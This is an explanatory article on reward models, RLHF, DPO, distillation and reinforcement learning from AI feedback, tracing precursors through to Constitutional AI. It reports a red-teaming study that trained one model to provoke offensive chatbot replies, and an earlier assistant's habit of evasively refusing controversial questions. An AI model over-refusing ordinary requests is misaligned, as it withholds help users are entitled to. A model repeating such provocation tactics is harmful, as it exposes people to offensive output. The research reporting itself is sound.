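# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and reward distillation: origins and definitions

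## What are reward models, AI feedback and distillation?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way of training a language model on another model's judgements. It descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT, and keeps most of that method but removes people from one part of it. "Reward distillation" is a looser term. Writers apply it to several techniques that copy judgements or scores from one model into another, some of which involve no reinforcement learning.

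The techniques behind reinforcement learning from AI feedback and reward distillation are older than those terms. Researchers were using the term "distillation" by 2015 and learning rewards from human comparisons in video games and simulated robotics by 2017.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, without further training, gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

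RLHF is one part of that further training. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example answers that people wrote. After that:

1. The model produces two responses to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and marks the better one.
3. From many thousands of such marks the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.)
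4. The first model, now the *policy*, responds to fresh prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) credits the use of this sequence on language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Most later work copies OpenAI's version, InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, because ranking nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons for little more work. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the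 original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The 31,000 prompts in the last stage carried no human labels, so a reward model was needed to score the responses. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which is more than people can provide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in Atari games and simulated robotics, where training can take thousands of hours of experience. They had people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained the agent against that function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

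### From comparisons to scores

The person in this pipeline only picks a winner, yet the reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

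The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap, so a single score means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

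To train the reward model, developers use this formula to compute the probability that the current scores give to the person's actual choice in each recorded comparison. They then adjust the model to lower the negative logarithm of that probability, which is the loss. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, the adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's.

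A *soft label* gives the probability that each of two options is preferred, such as 60 to 40, instead of 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues used a simple case of this when they let people mark two clips as equally good and split the label evenly in the loss function. Soft labels change what the reward model learns. With a 60 to 40 label, the loss is lowest when the two scores are about 0.41 apart, whereas with a 1 to 0 label on a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

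Human labels are noisy, which limits how well these methods can work. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied the training data 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so they matched a given contractor about as often as a second contractor did. To build the reward models, they took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output one number.

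### Reward minus a penalty

A policy that chases the reward model's score and nothing else will find responses that score well for bad reasons, because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted on a limited range of text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

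Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For a single response, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the policy has become ten times as likely to produce a response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 the penalty is 1.15 points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

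Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty serves to keep the policy producing text that the reward model can score accurately, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Optimising the objective requires reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete word choices, so gradients cannot pass from the score back through the sampled response to the policy. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps.

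### Training the policy on the pairs themselves

The objective has a solution that one can write down. For any reward function, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. With the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 from above and $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of producing A over B rise about fivefold. With $\beta$ at 0.1, they rise almost three-thousandfold.

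Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads this equation in the other direction. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also implies a reward, namely the one for which it would be the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for A and for B, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction about human preferences that contains no reward model:

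$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

If a policy has tripled the probability of A and left that of B unchanged, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 it implies a 63% chance that people prefer A. Developers can compare that number with the recorded choice and adjust the policy directly, using the same loss they would have used to train a reward model. The quantity $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. The update gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward misranks, and Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate without this weighting.

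In the original DPO experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Lambert reports that several groups have since found reinforcement learning slightly better, possibly because DPO learns from responses produced by other models or earlier versions of the policy. DPO is still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

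### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. It began as a way to make models smaller. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, describe how Buciluă and colleagues trained a small neural network in 2006 to mimic a large ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. The small network had a thousandth of the parameters and was often just as accurate. The method is to run unlabelled data through the large model, record its scores, and train the small model on those scores.

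The student often does better when trained on the teacher's scores than on the original labels. In a speech recognition test, Ba and Caruana trained a shallow network of about 12 million parameters on the original labels, and it got 23.1% of the speech sounds wrong. A shallow network of about the same size, trained on the scores of an ensemble, got 21.6% wrong.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name and the standard account of why it works. A label identifies a picture only as, say, a BMW, while a trained classifier gives a probability to every category. For the BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the one for "carrot". These ratios show which categories resemble each other, and a student model trained on the probabilities learns these similarities along with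 the answer.

A confident teacher's runner-up probabilities are so small that they barely affect training. In Ba and Caruana's example, a teacher's raw scores for three categories are 10, 20 and 30. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the third category 0.9999 and the other two almost nothing. Ba and Caruana therefore trained the student on the raw scores. Hinton and colleagues instead divide the scores by a constant, the *temperature*, before the conversion. At a temperature of 10, the same scores become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the student can learn the ordering of all three.

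Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test set when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the softened probabilities of a larger network, which itself made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. The small network still learned to recognise 3s from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" when shown other digits. After they corrected a single constant, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

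A language model is a classifier whose categories are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so distillation works for it too. Distillation has become a regular last stage of training. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train separate specialists for different skills and then merge them into a single student model by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student trains on its own outputs with the teachers' probabilities as the signal. Kimi K3 learned this way from nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten.

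A judgement between two responses has only two possible outcomes, so there is much less information to distil than in a prediction of a word or a classification of an image. A teacher's soft label adds only how strongly the teacher preferred one response over the other.

### Where a model can take over

A model can replace an existing part of the pipeline in two places. One is the source of the labels. The reward model's loss needs a pair of responses and a verdict on which is better, but the verdict doesn't have to come from a person. In some of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had already replaced the human labeller with a program that looked up the game's true score and always picked the better clip. In RLAIF the labeller is a language model, called the *judge*. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses this arrangement, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the human part of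 it as "weak supervision", since people write only the instructions that the judge applies. DPO can also train on a judge's labels, and Lambert notes that most of the popular preference datasets for DPO and its relatives now consist of such labels.

AI feedback can also supply the reward directly. During reinforcement learning, every response the policy produces must be scored, and an AI judge can do this without a reward model. This avoids training a reward model, but the judge must then run on every sample, and the computation required matters. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward model at 6 billion parameters, for a policy of up to 175 billion, partly to save computation. DPO has no separate source of reward, but a reward model can still serve as a teacher. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train a policy so that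 its implicit reward matches the reward model's scores.

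## Who used model-made feedback before it had a name?

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "RL from AI Feedback" in December 2022, when it described how Anthropic had trained an assistant on a model's preferences. Researchers had already used software to label comparisons and to supply rewards, in some cases years earlier. How closely each case resembles RLAIF depends on what did the judging, whether anyone trained a reward model on the judgements, and whether reinforcement learning followed.

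### Rewards from formulas

Researchers have used reinforcement learning on automatic scores in language work since at least 2015. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) lists the main examples. Translation researchers rewarded their systems with BLEU and summarisation researchers with ROUGE, two formulas that count the words and short phrases an output shares with a reference text. Others based rewards for melodies on music theory or used event detectors to score stories. Nguyen and colleagues (2017) trained on BLEU scores that they distorted with error models to approximate how people rate translations.

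A formula has no judgement to distil, and it rewards overlap whether or not the translation is good. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call such measures poor proxies that yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. Two groups on Ziegler and colleagues' list, Wu and Hu (2018) and Cho and colleagues (2019), had already replaced the formula with models of coherence. They trained these models on existing text, then used them as the reward for summaries and longer passages. By 2018, then, a neural network was providing the reward for a text generator without a person comparing the outputs.

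### Stand-ins for human labellers

In some of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a program that read the score. These experiments followed the same steps as canonical RLAIF. The program labelled pairs, the researchers fitted a reward model to the labels, and the agent trained against that model. They did this to benchmark human labels. On simulated robots, human labels were between half as efficient as the program's and just as efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

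People sometimes gave more useful feedback than the program. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which a simulated robot called Ant stood upright, and the robot learned more from that hint than from the program's labels. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent past a stage where random exploration rarely succeeds.

When the researchers collected all the program's labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless volleys. The program had made no labelling mistakes, but the reward model had seen only early play and captured only part of the true reward. This result matters for any later judge because it shows that even perfect labels do not guarantee a good policy.

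A program that reads off the right answer is still a weak precedent for RLAIF, which is meant for tasks where no such answer exists. Ziegler and colleagues came closer by using a judge trained on data. They trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones. A language model then wrote four continuations of each book excerpt, and the simulated labeller always chose the one that the classifier scored as most positive.

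In some runs they trained a reward model on the classifier's choices and used that model for reinforcement learning, as in canonical RLAIF. In others they used the classifier's score as the reward, as in direct RLAIF. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the first method did nearly as well as the second. Both methods therefore existed in 2019, although the researchers regarded them as a controlled test before the real experiment with people.

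In that experiment, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the one trained on the classifier's score 77% of the time. This is probably because the classifier was fitted to product reviews, and the way satisfied customers write is only loosely related to cheerful fiction.

### A classifier that rewarded an attacker

By February 2022 a language model was supplying the reward in a safety experiment. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted to find questions that would provoke DeepMind's chatbot, built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, into offensive replies. One copy of Gopher wrote the questions and the chatbot answered them. A version of Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies in a dataset of hostile conversations, estimated the probability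 $p$ that the answer was offensive. The reward for the question-writer was

$$r = -\log(1 - p)$$

The reward was 0.69 for a reply that the classifier rated 50% likely to be offensive, 2.3 for one rated 90% and 4.6 for one rated 99%. The training also included a KL penalty.

Before any training, half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. After reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible drew offensive replies. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as provocative as those written by people paid to attack chatbots.

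This is very nearly direct RLAIF, ten months before the name. However, the policy in training was the attacker, so the feedback never reached the chatbot, and the classifier could make only one kind of judgment, which it had learned from human-labelled examples. By a loose definition the classifier was an ordinary reward model, and in that sense RLHF and RLAIF differ little, because a network scores the policy's outputs in both. Bai and colleagues note that the reward in RLHF already comes from an AI preference model rather than from people directly.

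### Amplification and its distillation step

Safety researchers had meanwhile become interested in AI feedback for a different reason. They worried that people could not judge some work unaided, such as a transport plan for a whole city, and in 2018 they published three proposals for having AI help.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones. Training runs as follows:

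1. A human expert takes a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, and the expert combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the expert's part, both the splitting and the combining.
3. This imitator and the copies together answer a much larger number of questions.
4. The current model trains to predict those final answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

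The improved model then supplies the copies for the next round. One test task was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, the combined system uses the model to find its position after 20, then uses it again to find where 20 more would move it from there. Once the model can answer for 20 shuffles, the combined system can answer for 40, and the model learns to give that answer in a single step.

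The experiments covered five such algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task from the program, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. The experiments could not test whether people can split up messy real-world questions in the same way.

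The amplified system supplied answers for the model to copy, so this method used no judge, reward model or reinforcement learning. But the researchers suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it. That would be reinforcement learning on feedback that a model had helped to produce.

The word "distillation" does not appear in the paper. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), which gives the loop in one line of pseudocode. The new model is `Distill(Amplify(H, A))`, where `H` is the human and `A` the current model. *Iterated Amplification*, an index page on the web forum LessWrong, dates the post to 30 November 2018, the month after the paper, but the forum's copy is a repost, so the name may predate the paper.

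Cotra explains iterated distillation and amplification through AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves, a slow search runs the network many times to find better ones (amplification), and the network is then trained to predict the search's moves (distillation). As in the work of Hinton and colleagues, a fast student learns to reproduce the output of a slow teacher. In amplification, though, the teacher is partly made of copies of the student, so it improves every round.

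Cotra defines `Distill` broadly, as any "narrow, robust techniques" that train a model to do what its overseer already knows how to do. These include imitation and a form of reinforcement learning in which the overseer rewards each action for how reasonable it looks. Distillation in this sense can therefore be reinforcement learning on an AI-assisted overseer's rewards. One commenter objected that imitating the overseer was safe but maximising its rewards was not, and asked for separate names. The imitation version later became known as *imitative amplification*, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as repeatedly training a model to imitate its amplified self.

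### Debate and recursive reward modelling

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model by self-play to win arguments before a human judge. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali, and the first might reply that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time. The judge need not know about passports in advance, because the opponent has an incentive to mention them. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

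In debate, models produce the arguments and a person gives the verdict. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a reward model to predict the human verdicts and judge most debates. Their one machine experiment used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a person. An honest player and a liar both saw a handwritten digit, each committed to a claim about which digit it was, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one false digit beforehand. A search program chose the players' pixels, so the experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

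In the theory behind debate, the honest debater might need to simulate another system for an exponentially large number of steps, and the method worked only for systems without randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designed protocols that remove both restrictions. Later work on debate includes *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

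Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, the closest of the 2018 schemes to later practice because it keeps the RLHF pipeline. People train a first model with an ordinary reward model, then use it to help them evaluate a second model, which helps with a third. For example, someone training a model to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read every draft, so they would rely on an assistant that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and follows how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues describe this as amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. They ran no experiment, and left open whether one model's mistakes would grow in the next.

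They also expected the user to do a shrinking share of the evaluation as the chain lengthened. RLAIF reduces that share to zero for a given comparison, since the model chooses the winner and the person only sets the standard.

### Critics and written rules in 2022

In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this programme in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. For example, when one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Labellers with access to the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those without. Labellers still judged the summaries, and the researchers used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

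Two details nevertheless resemble later methods. The same models could judge whether a summary contained any flaw, and the researchers turned that judgment into a probability by comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No". The result is a soft label from a language model, for a single summary instead of a pair. Large models, unlike small ones, could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, and Constitutional AI's first stage relies on the same ability.

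Saunders and colleagues found that the models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, with no clear sign that this gap closes as models get larger. An AI's judgment may therefore reflect knowledge that is missing from its written reasons.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow came closest to the later method in form. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) describes training it on 23 written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and marked whether it had. The researchers used these marks to train a *rule reward model*, which predicts whether people would say the chatbot had broken a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to optimise the rule scores together with scores from ordinary preference models. When people tried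 to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Three months before Constitutional AI, Sparrow had written rules, a model that checked whether they were followed, and reinforcement learning that used that model's output. But the model had learned what each rule meant from human judgments, so a new kind of rule would normally have needed new conversations and new human labels.

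### What changed in December 2022

| Year | Work | What did the judging | Reward model trained on the judgements | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | BLEU and ROUGE rewards | A formula | No | Yes |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | A program that knew the true score | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | Nothing; the model copied answers | No | No |
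| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | A person; an image classifier in the test | Proposed | Proposed |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | A person with a model's help | Proposed | Proposed |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | A sentiment classifier, then people | Yes, and also direct scoring | Yes |
| 2022 | Perez and colleagues | A classifier for offensive replies | No, its score was the reward | Yes |
| 2022 | Saunders and colleagues | People with a model's critiques | No | No |
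| 2022 | Glaese and colleagues | People, one rule at a time | Yes | Yes |

If RLAIF means reinforcement learning on judgements made by software, it dates back at least to the 2017 experiments, and further if scores computed by a formula count as judgements. Each scoring system in these experiments could apply only one standard, which someone had programmed into it or trained into it with labelled examples. To reward politeness instead of cheerfulness, Ziegler and colleagues would have needed to find a new dataset and train a new classifier.

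Bai and colleagues replaced the special-purpose judge with a general language model. They gave it about ten principles in plain language and had it use them to choose between pairs of responses. Its choices supplied the harmlessness labels, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels, and the rest of the pipeline stayed the same as in RLHF. One of their stated aims was to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues showed that a similarly instructed model could also supply the reward itself.

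## Which paper introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback?

Bai and colleagues published *Constitutional AI* on 15 December 2022. The abstract calls the method "Constitutional AI" and its reinforcement learning stage "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. A later review, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), credits Bai and colleagues with the first test of RLAIF.

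Anthropic had already trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless using people's comparisons of its replies, but it had learned to be evasive. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could give stock refusals for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers had rewarded this. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that refused harmful requests and explained why. They also wanted people to be able to read the aims of training, because nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

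### Can a model tell which reply is less harmful?

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether language models could pick the better of two replies. They used 438 conversations, each ending in two replies they had already ranked. About half came from an older set on which models now scored well over 90%. They wrote the other 217 as harder tests, mostly about subtle harms, and included cases where a helpful and harmless reply should beat an evasive one.

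Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels were tested by having them score both replies, while ordinary language models were given a multiple-choice question. The language models got better with size, and the larger ones improved further when they wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). Averaging over five chains of thought helped a little more. Bai and colleagues concluded from the trend that models larger than the 52-billion-parameter ones in their main experiments would match the reward models. The answer key came from Anthropic, so the test measured agreement with the people who later wrote the principles.

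### Critique and revision

The supervised stage starts from an assistant trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone, which will help with almost anything. In Bai and colleagues' example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. A pre-written instruction then tells the assistant to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it answers that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hack. The researchers discarded the critique and kept the request with the rewritten reply.

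They ran this loop four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 pairs of instructions at random. One pair was about suitability for young children, and another was about whether the reply sounded like a sensitive friend or therapist. Of the 182,831 prompts, people wrote 42,496 while trying to provoke harmful replies, and a language model generated the rest.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 in total. They mixed in about 271,000 of the helpful assistant's replies to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful. This stage produced a model that already gave roughly the right kind of reply, which matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces.

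The researchers scored the revisions with reward models trained on human labels. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. When they read the revisions, they found that the first one had removed most of the harmful content. Using more principles made no clear difference to harmlessness.

Writing a critique first improved small models' revisions but helped large models only slightly. Many critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated. In a published example about shoplifting, the second critique calls the reply perfect. The fourth, presumably written under the principle about children, says that discussing illegality may be too intense for them, and the final revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal. The researchers still kept the critiques because this step might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

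### From a multiple-choice question to a reward

The second stage is RLAIF. It runs as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a prompt meant to provoke harm.
2. A program sets out the conversation, a principle and the two replies, marked (A) and (B), as a multiple-choice question. It draws the principle at random from a separate list of 16. One begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and asks for the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
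3. The judge, a pretrained language model, receives the question after a few worked examples. The program reads off the log-probabilities the judge assigns to (A) and to (B) as the answer, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. If they are 0.30 and 0.20, the soft label is 60 to 40.
4. The researchers train a reward model on these labels, mixed with people's comparisons for helpfulness.
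5. They train the policy against that reward model, starting from the model that wrote the replies in step 1.

The reward model in step 4 learned from 135,296 human comparisons, all about helpfulness, and 182,831 AI comparisons, all about harmlessness, so people supplied 43% of the labels. Bai and colleagues chose this split to show that the technique worked for harmlessness without human labels. They expected that helpfulness could also be trained without human labels, but did not test this.

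People also influenced the harmlessness training by writing the principles, the worked examples and nearly a quarter of the prompts. The helpful assistant that produced the revisions had been trained on human labels. The researchers claim only that no human label identified a harmful output.

In a variant, the researchers prompted the judge to reason step by step before answering. They used the helpful assistant as the judge because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. After writing reasoning that favored one reply, the judge usually gave that reply almost all the probability. The researchers therefore *clamped* the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%. A label of 97% became 60%, and one of 3% became 40%.

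### What a soft label teaches

The effect of clamping follows from the loss function for the reward model. Let $p$ be the label, meaning the probability that A is the better reply, and let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the gap between the two scores. The loss for this pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the slope of the loss simplifies to

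$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p$$

Training stops moving the scores when the slope is zero, which happens when the model's predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the label. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the label, so the fitted reward gap is the judge's confidence expressed as log-odds. A hard label has infinite log-odds, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

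The gap determines how much reinforcement learning changes the policy. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of producing A over B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table uses $\beta = 0.5$ as an illustration.

| Label for A | Fitted gap in reward | Factor on the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 16 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9,801 |
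| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Clamping at 60% caps the fitted gap at about 0.41. The reasoning judge's labels were nearly all extreme before clamping, so afterward each one showed little except which reply had won.

The reward model can still learn differences in strength from many labels, because the loss is linear in $p$ and the model fits the average over similar pairs. Suppose replies that explain a refusal win three out of four comparisons against bare refusals. The clamped labels average 55%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.20. Unclamped hard labels would average 75% and give a gap of 1.10.

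The cap holds only for the kinds of pairs the judge compared. As the policy changes, it produces replies unlike any in that data, and no label limits the scores the reward model gives them.

When the judge answered without reasoning, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge was fairly well calibrated: when it gave a reply a 70% chance of being better, that reply was better about 70% of the time. A hard label would have turned a near tie into a certainty. When the judge reasoned first, clamping its probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

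The researchers made these comparisons by reading the outputs and published no measurements for them. The derivation explains why the choice of label matters, but the best setting may differ with another judge or penalty strength.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

For the main results, crowdworkers held conversations with the models. At each turn, two different models each wrote a reply, and the worker chose one. The researchers converted these choices into separate Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared 24 snapshots (copies of the models saved at different points in training) using 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

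The models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, even those trained on human harmlessness labels, and more harmless than the model from the supervised stage alone. They were also more harmless at a given level of helpfulness. Using the reasoning judge made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The supervised stage alone produced an assistant that was less helpful than both the helpful-only model and the model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less harmful than the first but more harmful than the second.

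Bai and colleagues found no large loss of helpfulness from reinforcement learning with AI feedback, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists reduced helpfulness as a drawback of the method. It also cites an experiment with Llama 3-8B, a model about a sixth the size of Anthropic's, in which the extra synthetic data caused model collapse, a breakdown that can occur when a model trains on model-written text.

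### A baseline trained to a different standard

Bai and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison with human feedback. The human labels dated from their earlier work, when they had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless reply, and a refusal to engage counted as harmless. For the new tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers therefore judged the model trained on human labels by a different standard from the one it had learned.

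The human-feedback model's harmlessness ratings declined late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The gap between it and the helpful-only model was also much smaller than in the earlier study. The workforce had also changed, from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk for the old labels to workers from Surge AI for the new tests.

The AI judge did not have this problem, because the researchers wrote its principles after deciding what they wanted. The experiment therefore compared new AI labels with old human ones. To separate the effect of using an AI judge from the effect of changing the instructions, the researchers would have needed new human labels collected under the new instructions. Google researchers later compared AI and human feedback more directly.

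The same facts can also support the method. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive replies, AI feedback allowed it to rewrite some principles instead of collecting its harmlessness labels again, as human feedback would have required.

Bai and colleagues also measured harmfulness without comparing pairs of replies. They fine-tuned a language model to predict how workers would rate a conversation from 0 to 4, based on how successfully the workers had drawn out something harmful, and applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the models trained on human harmlessness labels and on AI labels both became less harmful. They caution that workers may use the scale differently.

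"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the AI-feedback model with the reasoning judge as similarly harmless to the human-feedback model and much less evasive in the published samples. When a user asked how to get rid of homeless people, the human-feedback model declined to respond, while the AI-feedback model called the idea inhumane and suggested affordable housing and mental health treatment. The evidence suggests that AI labels replaced human harmlessness labels without a loss of safety, and that the new standard removed most of the evasion.

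### When the policy trains for too long

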